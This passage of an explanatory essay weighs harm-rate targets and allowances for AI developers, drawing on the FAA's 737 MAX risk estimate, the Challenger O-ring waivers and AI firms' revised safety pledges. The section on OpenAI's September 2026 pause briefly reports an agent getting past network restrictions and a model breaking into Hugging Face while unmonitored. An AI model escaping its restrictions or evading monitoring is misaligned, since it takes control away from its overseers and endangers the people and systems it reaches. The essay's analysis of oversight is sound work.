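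However, the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The committee considers this far too optimistic, because one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic. If one pilot in ten failed, the chance of a crash in those eight months would rise from one in 40 to more than one in five. The interim measure depended on the same pilots, so the mistaken assumption made that measure look more effective as well as making a crash look less likely.

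Accounts differ on what the FAA was waiting for. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, testified that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash when it made the estimate. He later wrote that by the time of the November directive, the agency had already decided to require a change to the design of MCAS. The committee concluded that the FAA knew MCAS was a primary cause and was waiting for Boeing's fix. A developer making the comparison should therefore count the weeks until a remedy takes effect, which may be long after investigators find the cause.

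Congress also ordered a review of the FAA's method. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences made 13 recommendations for substantial improvements, although the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with the panel (The Columbian, *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*).

The second crash does not by itself prove that the decision was wrong. If a regulator made 40 decisions like this one, each with a true risk of one in 40, it should expect one disaster even if every decision was reasonable. The disaster would lead to hearings, while the other 39 decisions would get little attention. The stronger criticism of the FAA is that it could have known before the second crash that its assumption about pilots was doubtful. Judging the agency's general policy of allowing flights with interim measures would also require examining the decisions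 that ended well.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

A developer can also stop an activity completely while it investigates. After one of its agents got past network restrictions on 20 September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It used teams of AI agents to test the defences of its research systems and repaired the previously unknown weaknesses they found. It then resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

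The weaknesses are evidence that the pause was useful, because they were real whether or not a model in training would have exploited them. But nobody knows how much harm would have occurred if training had continued for those 11 days. OpenAI also said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, so the danger may have been smaller than the number of repairs suggests.

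Outsiders can't fully check whether the conditions for restarting were right. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

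The length of a pause matters less than what the developer must achieve before ending it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports an argument by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, that slowing down should mean allowing enough time to meet a safety standard rather than imposing a fixed delay. A fixed pause can end before the repairs are ready or continue needlessly after they are.

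OpenAI has not said how much the September pause cost. It writes that meeting the stricter security standards that followed the Hugging Face breach in July "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A pause in training disrupts users less than a rollback, because their existing models keep working. The developer bears most of the burden, partly by falling behind its rivals.

OpenAI cited this competitive disadvantage in November 2026 as a reason for industry-wide standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Such standards could let a developer be cautious without falling behind competitors. Until they exist, each developer is likely to include its lost lead in *C*, the cost of a needless remedy, and will sometimes wait when the people at risk would want it to act.

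## Whether an allowance would be abused

A developer that fears falling behind competitors has a reason to use any allowance to exceed its target. Even a careful developer might gradually start treating the excess as normal. The best-known example of this comes from NASA, before the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986.

### The Challenger O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped to lift the shuttle. Each had a steel case in several segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint against hot gas. NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected that the gas would never touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed what they did when it did:

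| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas ate 1.3 mm into a primary ring | NASA did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system or report it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| STS 41-B, February 1984 | Gas eroded primary rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 2.3 mm, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 2.4 mm missing, so flights continued |
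| STS 51-C, January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past primary rings in both boosters, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol concluded that the condition "is not desirable but is acceptable" |
| STS 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring at a nozzle never sealed and lost 4.3 mm, and the secondary ring lost 0.8 mm | Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
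| STS 61-A, October 1985 | Gas got past primary rings in two joints between segments | Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight |

A launch constraint is supposed to stop all launches until engineers have fixed a problem or shown that it will not recur. Mulloy told the commission that he took it to mean that the problem had to be addressed at the review before each flight. Seven flights went ahead under his waivers. The last was Challenger's, in which a booster joint leaked and all seven astronauts died.

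The loss on 51-B was nearly twice the supposed maximum of 2.3 mm. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that this should have cast doubt on the calculation for the other joints too. He replied that a leak test at low pressure had missed the bad seal, and that later tests used a higher pressure.

But the leak test contributed to the damage by forcing air through the putty that shielded the rings, leaving holes through which hot gas could reach them. As NASA raised the test pressure at the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. If a rise in that share had been set to trigger an investigation, it would have done so well before the last flight.

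### Vaughan's explanation and its critics

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits her 1996 book on the Challenger launch with popularising the idea. After each damaged flight, engineers acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched again. At the next review, they compared any new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard fell a little each time without anyone deciding to lower it.

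Vaughan explains why the warnings had so little effect:

- Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, and engineers believed they had fixed the fault.
- Some looked weak, because they came from unusual conditions, such as extreme cold, that nobody expected to recur.
- Others became routine, and frequent damage began to look like evidence that the joints were working as predicted.

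A developer can misread a harm rate in the same ways. In the running example, a week with four cases may be followed by a week with none, and a developer that has just adjusted a safeguard will be inclined to credit the adjustment for the drop.

On Vaughan's account, NASA's staff followed the procedures and believed that they had therefore done everything possible for safety. They stopped flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the schedule left no time for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

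The main criticism is that this explanation excuses the people who made the decision. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a review of Vaughan's book, Allinson signals this objection with the subtitle "The Banality and the Inevitability of Evil". Critics can point to considerable evidence that not everyone came to accept the damage as normal. NASA engineers called the joint design "completely unacceptable" in 1979. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his managers in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". His colleague Robert Ebeling told other engineers that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint.

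The accounts also differ on who knew about the O-ring problem. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about it and its history, and that the question is how they defined the risk. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that those who decided to launch did not know the rings' recent history or that Thiokol's engineers still objected. Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project for part of this period, later published a memoir, and the reviewer in *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) came away understanding the launch somewhat differently from Vaughan.

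If Vaughan is right, an AI developer with honest staff still needs fixed rules that don't depend on their judgement of what is normal. If her critics are right, it needs named people who answer for each decision, and a way for those who object to reach them. Both explanations could be true, and a developer could sensibly guard against both. Neither shows how often this kind of slide happens, since Challenger is famous because it ended in disaster.

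### Ways to abuse an allowance

A developer can abuse an allowance without falsifying any counts, for example by choosing the averaging window after seeing the results. The developer with the two-week spike averaged 5.25 per million over four weeks but 0.87 over the year, and only the yearly figure meets its target.

NASA's managers made a similar selection the night before the Challenger launch, perhaps without realising it. They compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have found damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, but on all four at 63°F (17°C) or below. Challenger's joints were at 31°F (−1°C).

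A developer could also abuse an allowance by reclassifying events. If it regrades half of its serious cases as moderate, its reported rate of serious harm halves. At NASA, an unsolved problem was reclassified as closed. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close its reports on O-ring erosion, although a task force was still looking for a fix. When the commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch. Mulloy called this an error, but the listing kept the launch constraint from coming up as an open item at the final review.

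A developer can also raise the target. This is legitimate if new evidence shows that the harm is less serious than the developer had thought, but not if the only reason is that the rate has gone up. Mulloy agreed with a commissioner that NASA had in effect relaxed its criteria in this way after the primary ring failed on 51-B.

Resetting the baseline is harder to notice. Suppose a developer investigates whenever the harm rate is more than 25% above its baseline, and every quarter it takes the previous quarter's rate as the new baseline. The rate starts at 0.40 per million and grows by 20% a quarter:

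| Quarter | Baseline | Trigger level | Actual rate | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 | No |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.58 | No |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 | No |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 | No |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 1.00 | No |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.19 | No |

In 18 months the rate has tripled. At 100 million conversations a week, that means 119 serious harms a week instead of 40. If the developer had kept the original baseline, the trigger would have fired in the second quarter. A fixed target of one per million would at least have exposed the problem in the sixth quarter, unless the developer had raised the target too.

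### How AI developers have changed their commitments

No AI developer has published a harm-rate target with an allowance, so nobody can yet check whether developers would abuse one. The nearest evidence is how they have handled other safety commitments.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached red lines. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers on the institute's panel of seven outside experts called this a "moving goalpost". The panel relied mainly on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, but outsiders can check whether a published pledge has changed.

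In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this condition is that a developer that pauses alone gives up its position to rivals who may be less careful. But every leading developer can make this argument at the same time, in which case none of them pauses.

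According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Neither proposal defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

OpenAI gave a different reason for rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thought the framework, mostly written in December 2023, poorly fit the systems it now builds. OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, after finding that its Astra model might have reached the framework's critical level for cybersecurity.

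That timing would worry anyone who expects developers to move a threshold once a model reaches it. But OpenAI also made its monitoring stricter, which addressed a gap that would have remained if it had never revised its rules. The model that broke into Hugging Face had run without monitoring because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it.

These cases show that developers revise safety commitments when competition or events make them inconvenient or outdated. They don't show that an allowance causes such revisions, because the pause pledges were promises to stop, not permission to exceed a limit temporarily.

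### Safeguards against abuse

A developer can prevent much of the manipulation by publishing its rules before each period begins. The rules would state the target, the averaging window, the date of the baseline and the definition of each kind of event. Any change should apply only to later periods. For a year after a change, the developer could report the harm rate under both the old and new rules, so readers could see how much of an apparent improvement came from the change. To stop the baseline from drifting, it could compare each quarter's harm rate with the rate at a fixed date as well as with the previous quarter's.

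Fixed rules are of little use if the person they bind can waive them. NASA had a written rule about launch constraints, but Mulloy could both impose a constraint and lift it. Someone outside the product team should therefore decide whether an excursion is acceptable, and that person needs independent authority and funding. NASA's in-house safety staff had neither, and Vaughan notes that they could not run their own tests to challenge an assessment.

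After the accident, the commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA set up the office but withheld that authority, and the safety staff at NASA's centres still got their funding from the activities they were checking. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after the agency had similarly come to accept damage from falling foam.

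AI developers have not settled this either. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The institute also finds it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

If the developer publishes every excursion, outsiders can spot a pattern that insiders have come to accept. Each report of an excursion should give its size and length, the number of people harmed, the cause if known, and who allowed the system to keep running. NASA's senior managers apparently did not know that Mulloy had imposed a constraint, although the agency's rules required him to tell them.

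Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) is an example of such openness about changed commitments. It is a public archive of safety goals that the company has completed, reworded or retired, with dates and reasons. One goal, about Claude's constitution (the document that describes how the model should behave), included a long-term aim of making egregious violations rare in real-world traffic. That aim resembles a harm-rate target without a number.

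In July 2026 Anthropic reworded the event that starts its 90-day deadline for updating the public constitution. On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, it retired the goal. It explained that a planned check of training data had found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. Whether or not readers accept these reasons, they can use the archive to compare the old wording with the new, but the archive did not stop Anthropic from dropping the goal.

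Outside evaluators can check figures that readers otherwise have to take on trust. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that developers pay some of the outside testers. At OpenAI, outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. NASA had an external safety panel, but it inspected infrequently, and engineers told it about a problem only if they already considered the problem serious. An evaluator of harm rates would need a regular random sample of conversations, with identifying details removed, and not just the cases the developer had flagged.

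### What EU and Californian rules would catch

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, applies to the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act. Those that sign agree to:

- monitor their models after release, for example through user feedback, reporting channels and analysis of logs
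- reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if serious incidents or near misses suggest that a risk is unacceptable or if safeguards are becoming materially less effective
- record how and why they change the framework, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days
- restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary if its risks are unacceptable or will foreseeably soon become so

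A rising harm rate could trigger these duties even if no single event was grave. A developer that saw its safeguards stopping fewer requests for help with biological weapons each month would have reason to reassess its framework before anyone was hurt. If the rise made an unacceptable risk foreseeable, the developer would also have to act.

However, the code does not specify how large a rise must be or how often to measure the rate. Developers define their own risk levels, which must be measurable but can be based on capabilities alone. The duties also cover only *systemic risks*, broadly those with large-scale effects, so a steady rise in wrong medical advice would be covered only if the developer had identified it as a systemic risk. Independent evaluators receive free access to the model, and the developer generally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. But the code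 does not guarantee them access to users' conversations, which they need to verify a harm rate.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A rising rate of smaller harms does not count as a critical safety incident, a gap that Gomez and colleagues criticise.

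The law could still have an indirect effect, because developers must follow their published frameworks. A developer whose framework included a trend trigger for a catastrophic risk would have to act on the trigger or face a penalty, which also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to leave it out.

### When a target has no tolerance

Without the allowance, developers would still have an incentive to manipulate the target, and that incentive could be stronger. They might respond by setting the target too loosely. In the running example, a developer whose true rate is one per million would breach a weekly limit of one per million in about a third of weeks. To reduce chance breaches to about one a year, it would have to set the limit at 2.5 per million, which allows five cases in the weekly sample. The true rate could then double, and the developer would still pass in almost four weeks out of five.

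Staff may also conceal or downgrade a case if admitting it automatically leads to a rollback or a penalty. The O-ring reports are a mild example. Managers had to deal with the problem before every flight while it was open, and one commissioner suspected that somebody wanted it closed to avoid the bother. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, a provision meant to reduce the fear of reporting. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether stricter targets make AI developers hide more, so it is unknown how much this provision helps.

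Challenger is a poor argument for zero tolerance, because NASA started with that policy. The design allowed no damage to the O-rings, so NASA had no rule for how much was too much, and managers made one up when damage appeared. A written allowance of 1.5 mm of damage to any ring, which nobody on the project could waive, would have stopped the launches by June 1985, when inspectors found the damage from flight 51-B.

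A written allowance is no safer than a strict target if the developer can rewrite it alone. Either would be harder to loosen if changes required an outside body's consent and could not apply to a period that had already begun.
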